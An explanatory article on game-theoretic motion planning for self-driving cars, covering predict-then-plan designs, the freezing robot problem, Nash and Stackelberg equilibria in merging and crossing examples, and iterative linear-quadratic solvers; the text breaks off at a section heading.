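# Game-theoretic planning for self-driving cars: how it models other road users, what it needs from sensors, and what happens when people do not follow the model

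## Why a self-driving car's plan depends on how others react

Game-theoretic planning is a way of choosing a self-driving car's movements that treats the people nearby as decision-makers who respond to the car and expect it to respond to them. It uses game theory, the study of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose. Researchers mostly apply it where two road users want the same piece of road at about the same time, as in a merge or a left turn across oncoming traffic. A road user is anyone moving on or across a road, including drivers, cyclists, pedestrians and self-driving cars. The ego vehicle is the self-driving car that the planner controls.

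### Perceive, predict, plan

Self-driving software usually runs in three steps. Perception turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a list of objects, each with a position, size and speed. Prediction forecasts where each object will be over the next several seconds. Planning searches for a path that makes progress, keeps the ride comfortable and avoids every object's forecast positions. The car drives the first part of that path, then repeats all three steps with new readings.

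Researchers call this arrangement predict-then-plan. Because the forecasts are complete before planning begins, they cannot depend on the plan. Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues wrote in *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) that most approaches in the literature worked this way, feeding forecasts to the planner as "unalterable moving obstacles". Frequent replanning only partly solves the problem. If a neighbouring driver slows down, the next forecast will include the slowdown, but the planner never chooses a movement in order to make the driver slow down.

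There are decent reasons to build a car that treats other road users as part of the environment. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, list low computing needs and simpler training among the advantages of this approach. They also point out that a real car cannot access other people's intentions and must work from what it can observe. On an open road with long gaps, ignoring other people's reactions does little harm.

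### A merge with no gap

In *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (2019), Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues simulated a car on a ramp beside a lane of dense, slow traffic. The vehicles in the lane are 4 metres long and move at about 5 metres per second (18 km/h), and some of the gaps between them are under 2 metres. A planner that assumes each vehicle will keep its present speed will predict that these gaps stay too small for the car to enter. Better forecasting software would not help much, because the forecast may well be correct. If the car just waits on the ramp, the other drivers have no reason to make room.

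Suppose the driver behind the gap slows from 5 to 4 metres per second for six seconds while the vehicle in front keeps its speed. The gap grows from 2 metres to 8, which leaves 2 metres at each end of a merging car, and making room delays the driver by a little over a second. People get into busy lanes this way every day. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes the ordinary version, in which a car starts nudging into the lane it wants and the cars already there slow down. Because the manoeuvre creates the gap, a planner that must find a gap before it starts can wait a very long time.

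Bouton and colleagues ran into a version of this while training merging software with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error to earn a higher reward. The program received plus 1 for reaching a point 50 metres past the merge and minus 1 for a collision. Some simulated drivers ignored the merging car, while others slowed down whenever it would reach the merge point first. When training began in dense traffic, the program learned to stay still on the ramp, which earned no reward but avoided the penalty. It had not learned that some drivers would let it in. Starting the training in lighter traffic fixed this.

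### The freezing robot problem

Trautman and Krause (2010) named this failure the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot*, a study of robots moving through crowds of pedestrians. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner rates every path forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes large, needless detours. Most robots built to move among people were vulnerable to this problem because nearly every study of such robots before 2010 used a predict-then-plan design, according to *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017).

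One possible cause is uncertainty in the forecasts. If a pedestrian's predicted speed can be off by half a metre per second, their predicted position can be off by half a metre after one second and by two and a half metres after five. With enough pedestrians, the areas where they might be overlap and cover the floor. Several research groups tried to solve this by forecasting each person's movement more precisely.

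People get through crowds by making room for each other. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argued that a planner that leaves this out will freeze in any crowd that is dense enough, however good its forecasts. Even with perfect knowledge of each person's path, the planner would find no way past a row of people walking shoulder to shoulder, though in reality they would part to let the robot through.

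Trautman tested the idea in a university cafeteria at lunchtime, over 488 runs. At close to one person per square metre, a planner that modelled people and robot avoiding each other performed about as well as humans steering the robot by remote control. A planner that forecast each person separately behaved unsafely more than three times as often. This is good evidence for walking-pace robots, gathered with cameras mounted overhead, and it carries over to cars only by analogy. (One hazard does seem likely to carry over: people crowded Trautman's robot once it paused, Caltech reports, and then it could not get moving again.)

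The evidence for cars comes mostly from simulation. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) compares five planners that use the same forecasting model and path-search method but connect them differently. When the task was to merge into an occupied adjacent lane, the predict-then-plan version merged in 37.5% of runs. The paper's own planner, which forecasts the neighbours' reactions afresh for different candidate paths, merged in 75%. The samples are small, and the percentages fit 6 and 12 merges out of 16, although the paper gives the number of runs as 20.

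Despite its caution, the predict-then-plan version was less safe than the paper's planner. On an on-ramp, it took 11.5 seconds on average to merge and collided in 10% of runs, while the paper's planner took 8.3 seconds and had no collisions. The other three planners also modelled reactions, but in simpler ways. They collided in 15% to 25% of runs because they overestimated how readily other drivers would yield. A planner that wrongly counts on other drivers to react can therefore do worse than one that expects no reaction.

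*When to Probe and When to Act* (Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu, 2026) still describes freezing as the routine result of predict-then-plan designs when other drivers' intentions stay unclear. It adds that fixed safety margins can keep a car stuck even after its predictions improve.

### A game of chicken

A self-driving car's best action depends on what the other driver will do, which in turn depends on what the car does, so the car's planner cannot work out one before the other. A game-theoretic planner therefore searches for a pair of actions in which each is the best response to the other. The simplest useful example is the game of chicken.

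Suppose two players, a self-driving car and a human driver, arrive together at a stretch of road with room for only one. Each must choose to go or to yield without knowing what the other has chosen. A strategy is a player's rule for choosing, which here means "go", "yield" or a random mixture of the two. A payoff measures how good an outcome is for a player. Here it is the number of seconds the player loses, with a minus sign, so higher is better and zero is best. In each cell below, the self-driving car's payoff comes first.

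| | Driver yields | Driver goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Car yields** | −3, −3 | −2, 0 |
| **Car goes** | 0, −2 | −100, −100 |

If one goes and the other yields, the one that goes loses nothing and the one that yields loses 2 seconds. If both yield, they hesitate and start again, and each loses 3 seconds. If both go, they crash. Counting a crash as a loss of 100 seconds greatly understates its harm, but it keeps the arithmetic easy to follow.

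A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other does. If the driver goes, the car's best response is to yield, since −2 is better than −100. If the driver yields, the car's best response is to go, since 0 is better than −3. Likewise, the driver's best response is to yield if the car goes and to go if the car yields.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing only its own. Two of the four cells are Nash equilibria, the one where the car goes and the driver yields and the one where the driver goes and the car yields. The other two are not, because either player would do better by going when both yield, and much better by yielding when both go.

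These two equilibria are "pure", meaning that nobody randomises. There is also a mixed one. Let *p* be the probability that the driver goes. Going gives the car an expected payoff of −100*p*, and yielding gives it −2*p* − 3(1 − *p*). The car is willing to randomise only if the two are equal:

−100*p* = −2*p* − 3(1 − *p*), so *p* = 3/101, or about 0.03.

The same calculation with the roles swapped gives the car's probability. In the mixed equilibrium, each goes about 3% of the time, independently of the other, so both go in about 0.09% of encounters, or one in 1,100.

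It is a poor way to share a road, because both players yield in 94% of encounters and each loses 2.97 seconds on average, which is worse than letting the other through every time. With a more realistic crash penalty of 10,000 seconds, they stall even more often. Each goes with a probability of 0.0003, so both go about once in 11 million encounters, and both yield in almost all the rest.

The figure of 3% is also the point at which the car's best response switches from going to yielding, and the freezing robot problem reappears here. Suppose a predict-then-plan car forecasts a 5% chance that the driver goes. It would lose 5 seconds on average by going and 2.95 by yielding, so it yields. If the driver reasons the same way about the car, both wait. Each has responded sensibly to its forecast, but neither forecast took into account that the other side was waiting too.

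The game alone does not determine who goes first, because nothing in the table favours either of the two pure equilibria. Both remain even if the driver is more impatient, with a penalty for yielding of 4 seconds instead of 2. On a real road, something outside the table usually settles the order, such as a give-way sign or one car already being halfway into the gap. A planner can compute one equilibrium correctly and still be heading for a crash if the driver acts out the other.

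Chicken is a noncooperative game, in which each player pursues its own objective and the players cannot make a binding agreement. In both pure equilibria, one player gives way out of self-interest. (Trautman uses "noncooperative planner" differently, for a planner that ignores mutual avoidance.) Lin and Tian (2025), in *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving*, contrast such games with cooperative ones, in which vehicles coordinate, for instance by radio, to improve a shared outcome. A self-driving car has no such channel with a stranger's car, so the noncooperative model is the natural one.

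### From pursuit games to merging cars

The study of games between moving vehicles is older than self-driving cars. The mathematician Rufus Isaacs worked from 1948 to 1954 at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that then worked largely on military problems. His colleagues were discussing how a missile should chase an aircraft, but every scheme failed against some evasive move. Isaacs concluded that finding the best pursuit also required considering the best evasion. MacTutor's *Rufus Philip Isaacs* quotes the opening example of his 1951 report *Games of Pursuit*, in which a driver tries to run down a pedestrian in a large, empty parking lot.

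Isaacs had found a way to analyze games in which players steer continuously instead of choosing once. His theory circulated only inside RAND until he published his book in 1965, according to *Rufus Philip Isaacs and the Early Years of Differential Games*, a survey by M. H. Breitner. His games were zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player gained, the other lost. That suits problems involving missiles, but ordinary traffic is general-sum, because the players' interests partly overlap. For example, two drivers may compete for a gap, but neither wants a crash.

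*A merging-giveway interaction model of cars in a merging section* (Kita, 1999) used this kind of game to study merging from a motorway ramp. Many earlier traffic studies had covered only how cars on the main road affect the merging car. Kita noticed that drivers on the main road often change lanes to let someone in, so each car affects the other. He modelled the interaction as a two-person, noncooperative, non-zero-sum game and applied the model to videotaped traffic. His aim was to describe human drivers, and the study involved no self-driving cars.

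Around 2016, researchers moved from describing traffic to controlling a car. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) presents a planner that models a human driver as choosing the best reply to the car's movements, then chooses the car's movements based on that reply. In a poster by Sadigh and colleagues, the car merges behind the human driver when the planner treats the human as a moving obstacle, but merges ahead when it anticipates that the human will brake. The planner also made the car back up slightly at an intersection to get the human to go first, although nobody had programmed any signals. Tests with human participants suggested that the planner could bring about the intended reactions.

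Two years later, Fisac and colleagues objected that the new planner had the human adapt to a fixed path for the car, reversing the mistake of predict-then-plan, which had the car adapt to fixed human paths. The new planner also assumed that the human could see or exactly predict the car's path, which is hardly realistic beyond a very short time, and it could make the car too aggressive. They proposed letting the car and the human influence each other over several seconds, with each able to respond as the situation changes.

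## The encounter as a dynamic game: costs, information and order of moves

Drivers approaching a merge have several seconds in which to speed up, slow down, watch each other and change their minds. A dynamic game can represent this, unlike the game of chicken, in which each player chooses only once. In a dynamic game, players act over time, and their actions change a shared state, such as their positions and speeds. To write one down, a designer has to decide what the state contains, how it changes, what each player wants and what each player can see when choosing.

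### States, controls and motion

A planner divides the next few seconds into short steps. At each step *t*, the state *x*(*t*) describes the scene. In *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, it holds the coordinates, speed and heading of each vehicle, along with the road and lane boundaries. Each player then picks its controls, which for a car are the steering angle and the acceleration. If the self-driving car is player 1 and a human driver is player 2, the next state is

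*x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*x*(*t*), *u*₁(*t*), *u*₂(*t*)),

where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the two players' controls and *f* is a model of how vehicles move.

A common choice for *f* is the kinematic bicycle model, which merges each axle's two wheels into one. Hu, Fisac and colleagues (2024) used it for a simulated car race in *Think Deep and Fast*. The model describes each car with four numbers, two for its position and one each for its heading and speed. In a step of length Δ, a car at speed *v* moves a distance *v*Δ along its heading, and its speed changes by its acceleration times Δ. Its heading turns by Δ(*v*/*L*)tan *δ*, where *L* is the distance between the axles and *δ* is the steering angle. For example, if a car with 2.7 metres between its axles travels at 10 metres per second with its front wheels turned by 5 degrees, it moves 1 metre and turns by about 1.9 degrees in a tenth of a second.

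Fisac and colleagues modelled one self-driving car and one human-driven car, each described by four numbers, which gives a joint state of eight numbers. They limited their study to two vehicles because the computation grows exponentially with the number of vehicles. Both studies also assume that the players can observe the state exactly, which no real car's sensors can guarantee.

Unless they collide, the two cars affect each other only because each player's cost depends on where the other car is. If the human driver brakes, the self-driving car's equations of motion stay the same.

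### What each player wants

A cost function expresses what a player cares about as a number that the player tries to minimise. In the notation of Hu and colleagues, slightly simplified, player *i* has the total cost

*J*ᵢ = Σ *c*ᵢ(*x*(*t*), *u*₁(*t*), *u*₂(*t*); *θ*ᵢ),

where the sum runs over all the steps in the planning period and *c*ᵢ is the cost of a single step. The parameters *θ*ᵢ describe what this particular player is like, for example how much they mind being late. Many papers use a reward to be maximised instead, which is the same thing with a minus sign.

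For driving, the cost of one step might be

*w*₁(speed − preferred speed)² + *w*₂(acceleration)² + *w*₃(distance from lane centre)² + *w*₄(penalty for being close to the other car).

The weights *w*₁ to *w*₄ set how much delay, discomfort, untidy driving and risk count relative to one another. Lin and Tian give a similar list for highway lane changes, where the usual penalties are for sudden braking, short following distances and a high risk of collision. Only the closeness penalty in this formula involves the other car, but it is enough to make the two cars' planning problems a game, because the best speed for one car depends on where the other will be.

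The choice of terms can produce behaviour that the designer never explicitly asked for. Fisac and colleagues gave their simulated car a target speed slightly above the human driver's and a preference for being in front. In an overtaking test, the car closed in on the driver from behind because its planner predicted that this would give the driver a reason to change lanes. If the driver stayed in the lane, the car changed lanes itself and went around. Most people would call the first manoeuvre tailgating. Fisac and colleagues note that solving the game does not in itself make a car aggressive, and that a designer could add a penalty for making other vehicles manoeuvre abruptly.

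Driving games are general-sum rather than zero-sum, because *J*₁ and *J*₂ do not always add up to the same total. A crash raises both. Even racing is not purely zero-sum. In the race that Hu and colleagues simulated, the car behind is rewarded for overtaking and its rival for blocking, but both costs also include lap time and safety.

The opposite extreme is a game in which everyone has the same cost function. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) describes this as the easiest assumption to work with, because the robot can plan for both parties as though the person were an extra part of its own body. People will not follow such a plan exactly, but the robot can replan when they deviate. In an online experiment in which 234 people solved route-finding puzzles with a robot, teams finished significantly faster when the robot kept revising the joint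 plan than when it stuck to the original. Drivers are a harder case because each is trying to get somewhere different.

The planner can handle collision avoidance through the closeness penalty above, which it trades off against delay and comfort, or through a constraint, such as "the cars must be at least 2 metres apart at every step", which no saving in time can override. Unlike a limit on one car's steering, this constraint applies to both cars at once, so whether one car's path is allowed depends on the path the other takes. Game theorists call a solution with such shared limits a generalised Nash equilibrium.

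A shared constraint does not specify which car has to make room. Two cars can keep 2 metres apart if either one swerves, or if both swerve a little. Hu and colleagues resolved this in their race by making only the car behind responsible for avoiding a collision. If a planner for public roads imposes the constraint on both players, its plan relies on the human driver to help avoid a collision.

### Who commits first

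Once the costs are in place, the planner needs a rule for what counts as a solution. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can lower its cost by changing only its own strategy:

*J*₁(*u*₁, *u*₂) ≤ *J*₁(*u*₁′, *u*₂) for every alternative *u*₁′,

and the same holds for player 2. Here *u*₁ and *u*₂ without a *t* stand for whole sequences of controls. The players choose at the same time, so neither sees the other's choice before making its own. Each still has to know enough about the other's costs to work out what the other will do.

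A Stackelberg equilibrium, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, has an order of moves. A leader commits first, and a follower sees the commitment and makes the best response to it. If BR₂(*u*₁) is the response that minimises player 2's cost after player 1 has chosen *u*₁, then a self-driving car that leads will choose

the *u*₁ that minimises *J*₁(*u*₁, BR₂(*u*₁)).

A car looking for a Nash equilibrium takes the driver's behaviour as given, while a car that plans as the leader expects its own choice to change that behaviour.

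Moving first is a large advantage in the game of chicken. If the self-driving car really commits to going and the driver notices in time, the driver will yield, so the order of moves determines which of the two pure equilibria occurs.

According to Lin and Tian, researchers have used Stackelberg games for following, lane changing and merging on highways, and for roundabouts and overtaking in races. The model fits best where one vehicle visibly acts before the other can, for example when the front of a car is already in a gap.

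### Two cars and one crossing point

The following example is small enough to solve by hand. Car A is self-driving and car B has a human driver. Their paths cross, and at their present speeds they would reach the crossing point at the same moment. Suppose it is already clear that B will cross first (the game in which A crosses first is the mirror image). Both would prefer A to arrive 2 seconds after B.

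A can slow down and arrive *a* seconds later than planned, and B can speed up and arrive *b* seconds earlier. The gap is then *a* + *b*, which falls short of the target by 2 − *a* − *b*. Each player dislikes changing its own arrival time, and both dislike a short gap:

A's cost = *a*² + 4(2 − *a* − *b*)²

B's cost = *b*² + 4(2 − *a* − *b*)²

The factor of 4 means that a gap 1 second too short is as bad for a player as shifting its own arrival by 2 seconds.

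If A is a predict-then-plan car, it forecasts that B will hold its speed, so *b* = 0 and A's cost is *a*² + 4(2 − *a*)². This is smallest where its derivative, 2*a* − 8(2 − *a*), equals zero, which gives *a* = 1.6. A makes the whole adjustment, leaving a gap of 1.6 seconds.

If B might also adjust, A's best response depends on *b*. Setting the derivative of A's cost with respect to *a* to zero gives 2*a* = 8(2 − *a* − *b*), or

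*a* = 0.8(2 − *b*).

So A makes up 80% of whatever shortfall B leaves. The game is symmetrical, so B's best response is *b* = 0.8(2 − *a*). In a Nash equilibrium both equations hold at once. Substituting one into the other gives *a* = *b* = 8/9, or about 0.89, and a gap of 1.78 seconds.

Now let A lead. Its planner knows that B will respond with *b* = 0.8(2 − *a*), so the gap will fall short by only 0.2(2 − *a*). Putting this into A's cost gives

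*a*² + 4 × 0.04(2 − *a*)² = *a*² + 0.16(2 − *a*)².

The derivative is zero when 2.32*a* = 0.64, so *a* is about 0.28. B then arrives 1.38 seconds early, and the gap is 1.66 seconds.

| What A's planner assumes | A's delay (s) | B's advance (s) | Gap (s) | A's cost | B's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B will not react | 1.60 | 0 | 1.60 | 3.20 | 0.64 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.78 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
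| A leads, B follows | 0.28 | 1.38 | 1.66 | 0.55 | 2.38 |

As A relies more on B's response, its own delay falls from 1.6 seconds to 0.28. As leader, A has little reason to slow down, because B will cut its own delay by 0.8 seconds for every second A adds, so the gap grows by only 0.2 seconds. The costs in the table also depend on B doing what the planner assumed.

The difference looks larger in metres and seconds. Suppose both cars are 60 metres from the crossing and travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h). A car that expects no reaction slows to an average of 7.9 metres per second. When it leads, it slows only to 9.6, but its plan requires B to average 13 metres per second (47 km/h) to the crossing. The plan would fail if B's human driver chose not to speed up.

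A's cost function leaves out B's effort, but the designer can change this. Suppose A still leads but minimises the sum of the two costs. With B's response included, the sum is *a*² + 0.96(2 − *a*)², and the best delay is 0.98 seconds. B then arrives only 0.82 seconds early. The order of moves and B's behaviour as follower have not changed, but A now makes more than half of the total adjustment.

Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues (2018), in *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging*, built a planner with an adjustable setting of this kind, called a selfishness factor, which controls how much weight the planner gives to the other driver's reward. They tried six settings with 21 people on a simulated highway, where the self-driving car and the human driver had to merge into each other's lanes, and found that the setting affected how long both took. A designer can therefore make the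 car considerate without giving up the leader's role.

Sharing an objective is different from considering another person's costs. If A's planner assumed that B also wanted to minimise A's cost function, its solution would be *a* = 0 and *b* = 2, because that function does not include B's effort. A would continue at full speed and leave B to create the whole gap.

### Fixed plans and plans that react

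In the crossing example, each player makes one choice. In a game with many steps, what each player can see along the way also matters. An open-loop strategy fixes all of a player's actions at the start, so the action at step *t* depends only on the initial state *x*(0). For example, a driver might decide at the top of the ramp to brake for two seconds and then accelerate, whatever happens. A feedback strategy picks each action from the current state *x*(*t*), so the driver might brake while the other car is alongside and accelerate once it has passed.

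Either kind of strategy can go with either kind of equilibrium, so a planner may look for combinations such as an open-loop Nash equilibrium or a feedback Stackelberg equilibrium. Letting players see more does not always help them.

An example with the approach to the crossing split into two halves shows why. In each half, A can lose some time and B can gain some, and each player's cost includes the square of its own change in that half. The shortfall in the gap still has a weight of 4 and counts once, at the end. In the open-loop Nash equilibrium, each player shifts its arrival by 0.47 seconds in each half. The final gap is 1.88 seconds, and each player's cost is 0.50.

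With feedback strategies, both players look again at the halfway point. Suppose *g* seconds of the gap are still missing. The Nash equilibrium of the second half has each player making up 4*g*/9, at a cost to each of 20*g*²/81. When A chooses its delay *a*₁ for the first half, and B its advance *b*₁, A is therefore minimising

*a*₁² + (20/81)(2 − *a*₁ − *b*₁)².

A now loses little by leaving some of the gap until later, because B will notice and make up part of it. B can reason the same way about A, so each contributes only 0.33 seconds in the first half and must contribute 0.60 in the second. The final gap shrinks to 1.85 seconds and each player's cost rises to 0.55, so both do worse than if neither could look.

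Drivers watch what others do, so feedback strategies are usually the more realistic model. They are also much harder to compute, because the planner needs an action for every state that might arise, not only for those along a single path.

Many planners use receding-horizon planning as a compromise: the car drives only the first part of each plan before computing a new one. Each new plan may still be open-loop, meaning that it does not account for later responses.

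### Planning to influence a driver

Sadigh and colleagues started the line of work in which a self-driving car deliberately influences human drivers. Their 2016 planner makes the car a Stackelberg leader and the human driver a follower. Dragan, a co-author of that study, gives three reasons for not computing a full equilibrium. Solving the whole game takes too much computation. When the two players have different objectives, there will be many equilibria, and the planner cannot determine which one the driver has in mind. A full equilibrium would also be a poor model of how people make everyday decisions.

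The leader-follower version replaces the game with one optimisation inside another. For each candidate plan for the car, an inner calculation finds the driver's best path, taking that plan as fixed. An outer calculation then picks the plan that gives the car the best result, given the driver's response. The car repeats both calculations after each action.

The inner calculation needs a cost function for the driver. Sadigh and colleagues obtained one with inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers what someone is trying to achieve from examples of what they do. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes the driver's reward as a weighted sum of features, such as the distances to the road edges, lane boundaries and other cars. The researchers chose the features by hand and estimated the weights from people's driving in a simulator. In the 2016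 planner, the weights were set before the encounter, so the planner used the same priorities for every driver.

The planner improves a candidate plan by making many small changes to it. For each change, it asks how the car's result would be affected directly and how it would be affected through the driver's reaction. Written with costs, the total effect is

d*J*₁/d*u*₁ = ∂*J*₁/∂*u*₁ + (∂*J*₁/∂*u*₂) × (dBR₂/d*u*₁).

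The part after the plus sign is the influence term. In the crossing example, where *s* is the shortfall 2 − *a* − *b*, a little more delay directly changes A's cost at a rate of 2*a* − 8*s*. B's response falls by 0.8 seconds for each extra second of A's delay, so the influence term is (−8*s*) × (−0.8) = 6.4*s*. The sum is 2*a* − 1.6*s*. The influence term cancels 80% of A's incentive to slow down, which accounts for the whole difference between the Nash delay of 0.89 seconds and the leader's delay of 0.28 seconds.

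The planner computed how to produce the effects on drivers that its designers chose. It could merge ahead of a driver, or move a driver into a third lane by blocking the other two. At an intersection, it backed up because the researchers had given the car a higher reward if the human went first, as Dragan explains.

The user study put people in a driving simulator with the self-driving car and compared the new planner with one that treated the driver as a moving obstacle. The car earned a significantly higher reward with the new planner because of how people reacted to it. This reward measures how well the car's objectives were met, not whether drivers found the encounter safe or pleasant. People may also give way differently in a simulator, where a crash can't hurt them.

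In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (2018), Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues extended the work by setting out the full two-player game and listing the assumptions needed to reduce it to something a computer could solve. They still modelled the car as the leader and the human driver as the follower, but they treated drivers as only roughly optimal. They also let the car learn about an individual driver during the encounter, for instance by inching forward at an intersection to see whether the driver would let it through. More user studies supported the model.

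### How much the driver knows

The 2016 planner assumes that the driver knows the car's plan, which is demanding even in the crossing example. B's driver would see A slow from 10 metres per second to 9.6. From this barely visible change, the driver would have to infer that A plans to arrive 0.28 seconds late and no later, and then start speeding up. To most drivers, A would seem not to have noticed them.

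Fisac and colleagues used simulations to test how this assumption affects a car's driving. In one test, the car had to pass a human driver in the next lane and merge in front. When the planner included the influence term, the car began to merge before it had finished overtaking, and the two collided. Without the term, the same planner overtook first and then merged safely. In some other situations the term made no difference, and it took a lot of computation, so they left it out.

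In another test, they gave a planner with the same assumption a longer horizon of 2 seconds and let it search from several starting points. The simulated driver ahead drove at a steady 24 metres per second. At every step, the planner predicted that the driver would accelerate as hard as possible for the next second to make way for the car. The driver never did, and the car had to brake abruptly. The longer horizon did not help because the planner's assumption about what the driver knew was still wrong.

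Their own design changes what each player can see. It plans 5 seconds ahead in half-second steps, using a simplified model of the cars' motion. At each step, the driver sees the current state and the car's current action and responds to them, but does not see the rest of the car's plan. This is a feedback Stackelberg game, in which the car leads for half a second at a time rather than for the whole encounter. A separate planner with a detailed model of the car handles the next half-second of driving and uses the results of the longer game to judge which positions are worth reaching.

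The design also allows for drivers who do not always pick the best response. The probability of each response is proportional to e^(*βQ*), where *Q* is how good the response is for the driver and *β* represents confidence in the planner's model of the driver. This is a form of quantal response, in which people choose better actions more often but not always. If one of two options is better by 2 points, its predicted probability is 88% when *β* = 1 and 65% when *β* = 0.3.

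With *β* = 1, the car overtook the human driver, but with values below 0.3 it stayed behind because an unpredictable driver made overtaking too risky. A planner can thus become more cautious when confidence in its model falls, without a separate rule for doing so. The approach worked in all three of the paper's main scenarios, while a planner that looked only half a second ahead succeeded only in the easiest. But the scenarios were few and hand-picked, and the drivers were simulated. Each driver could also accurately predict the car's next half-second of movement, which made the test somewhat easier.

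Neither version of the leader-follower game accounts for what a driver learns from one encounter to the next. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) object that such planners model a person as reacting to a given movement in the same way every time. A driver may slow down the first few times a self-driving car cuts in, but later start accelerating to keep it out. In the paper's studies, people responded to existing planners at first, but over repeated encounters they learned to avoid or ignore the robot.

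Their alternative adds the driver's current strategy, such as defensive or aggressive, to the state of the game. The car cannot observe this strategy directly, so it continually estimates what the strategy is and how its own behaviour is changing it, then uses both estimates to plan. They show that the planners of 2016 and 2018 solve simplified versions of this problem, in which the driver's strategy does not change in response to the car over the long run.

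They tested the approach with 11 people interacting with a drone and 20 people driving a simulated car beside a self-driving one. Over more than 25 encounters, it kept its influence better than existing methods. However, they define a robot as influencing someone only when the change in that person's behaviour raises the robot's reward. A car that keeps drivers giving way for longer therefore counts as a success even if the drivers are no better off.

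## Computing an equilibrium fast enough to drive

The crossing game took only a few lines of algebra because each driver made one or two choices. A real planner has to choose steering and acceleration for every vehicle at perhaps 50 time steps, and finish before the scene changes much. Planners commonly have a tenth of a second, during which a car travelling at 10 metres per second covers a metre.

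### Why a planner cannot check every state

Dynamic programming solves a feedback game exactly by working backwards from the end. The designer lays a grid over all possible states. For the last time step, the computer compares every pair of actions at each grid point, finds the equilibrium and records how well each player does. It then moves back one step, uses the recorded values to evaluate the state that each pair of actions leads to, and repeats the process until it reaches the present.

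The grid quickly becomes too large as cars are added. If four numbers describe a car and each can take 50 values, one car has 6.25 million possible states and two cars have 39 trillion joint states. Each further car multiplies the total by another 6.25 million, so faster computers make little difference.

Fisac and colleagues kept dynamic programming but shrank the state. The 5-second game in their planner uses only three numbers: how far the self-driving car is ahead of the human driver, the car's position across the road, and the difference in speed. The resulting grid has about 74,000 points, and a second version that adds the driver's position across the road has 226,800. These simplifications rely on a straight highway where the driver's average speed stays near 30 metres per second.

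The three-number game assumed that the driver would stay in the left lane, so the car could only go around. Adding the fourth number let the planner also consider getting the driver to move over, which produced the tailgating in the overtaking test.

One approach solves the long-horizon game in advance and stores the results in a look-up table. During the drive, the short-range planner scores each candidate movement by adding its reward over the next half second to the stored value of the position where the car would end up.

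The main weakness is that designers would need a separate table for each kind of situation the car might meet. Adding a third vehicle, described by three more numbers, would enlarge the grid from 226,800 points to about 4.3 billion.

### Planning again several times a second

Most later planners look for an equilibrium along one set of paths starting from the present, rather than trying to cover every state. They rely on receding-horizon planning to correct errors, since each new plan starts from where everyone actually is. The planner can save a lot of time by using the previous solution as its starting guess, which is called a warm start.

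*Efficient Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations for Nonlinear Multi-Player General-Sum Differential Games* (Fridovich-Keil, Ratner and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of this with a small wheeled robot crossing a room where two people were walking. The robot planned 10 seconds ahead and replanned every quarter of a second. At one point a person turned sharply right, which the computed equilibrium had not included, and the next plans steered the robot clear of both people. A motion-capture system supplied everyone's position, so the robot did not depend on its own sensors.

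Replanning can correct a wrong prediction only after the error becomes visible. At walking pace there is usually still enough time to react, but a car at road speed may need tens of metres to stop.

### Iterative linear-quadratic games

The costs in the crossing game were quadratic, so each player's best response was a linear equation, and solving the two equations together gave the equilibrium. Any game with linear equations of motion and quadratic costs can be solved in much the same way, however many steps it has. Driving does not fit this form, since steering is not linear and a penalty for closeness may apply only below a certain distance. The robot's planner therefore used Fridovich-Keil and colleagues' method, which solves a series of linear-quadratic games, each approximating the real game near the current guess.

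The method needs the present state, a model of motion, a cost function for every player and a first guess at everyone's strategies. It then repeats five steps:

1. Simulate all the players with their current strategies and the full equations of motion.
2. At each time step, replace the equations of motion with linear ones that are accurate for small departures from the simulated paths.
3. Replace each player's cost with a quadratic that has the same slope and curvature at that point.
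4. Solve this simpler game exactly, from the last time step back to the first.
5. Move every strategy part of the way towards the solution.

The loop ends when the paths stop changing.

The fourth step uses coupled Riccati equations. In the two-stage version of the crossing game, each player used a quadratic for the cost of the second half to choose its first adjustment. The Riccati equations compute such quadratics for all players at once, working backward through every time step.

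The output is a feedback strategy for each player:

*u*ᵢ(*t*) = *û*ᵢ(*t*) − *P*ᵢ(*t*)(*x*(*t*) − *x̂*(*t*)) − *ηα*ᵢ(*t*).

The hats mark the controls and states of the latest simulation. *P*ᵢ sets how strongly the player reacts when the real state differs from the simulated one, *α*ᵢ is the correction from the fourth step, and *η* is the fraction of that correction the solver applies.

Applying the whole correction often made the method diverge, because the new paths were too far from the old ones for the approximations to hold. Applying a small fraction of it, such as 0.01, usually worked. In ordinary optimisation, a solver can test a step by checking whether the cost has fallen. A game has several costs, and a step that lowers one may raise another, so Fridovich-Keil and colleagues had no such test and could not guarantee convergence.

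As players are added, computing time grows far more slowly than with a grid. The work at each time step is proportional to *N*³*n*³, where *N* is the number of players and *n* is the number of values in the state. Going from two cars to four doubles both, which multiplies the work by 64, whereas the grid described above would need 39 trillion times as much. In 2019, a laptop solved a 5-second intersection game with two cars and a pedestrian in under 250 milliseconds. With warm starts, the robot's planner took under 50 milliseconds.

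The method only penalizes collisions, so a large enough gain elsewhere in the objective can outweigh the penalty. It also finds an equilibrium of the last approximate game, which is not always an equilibrium of the real game.

### Newton's method with hard constraints

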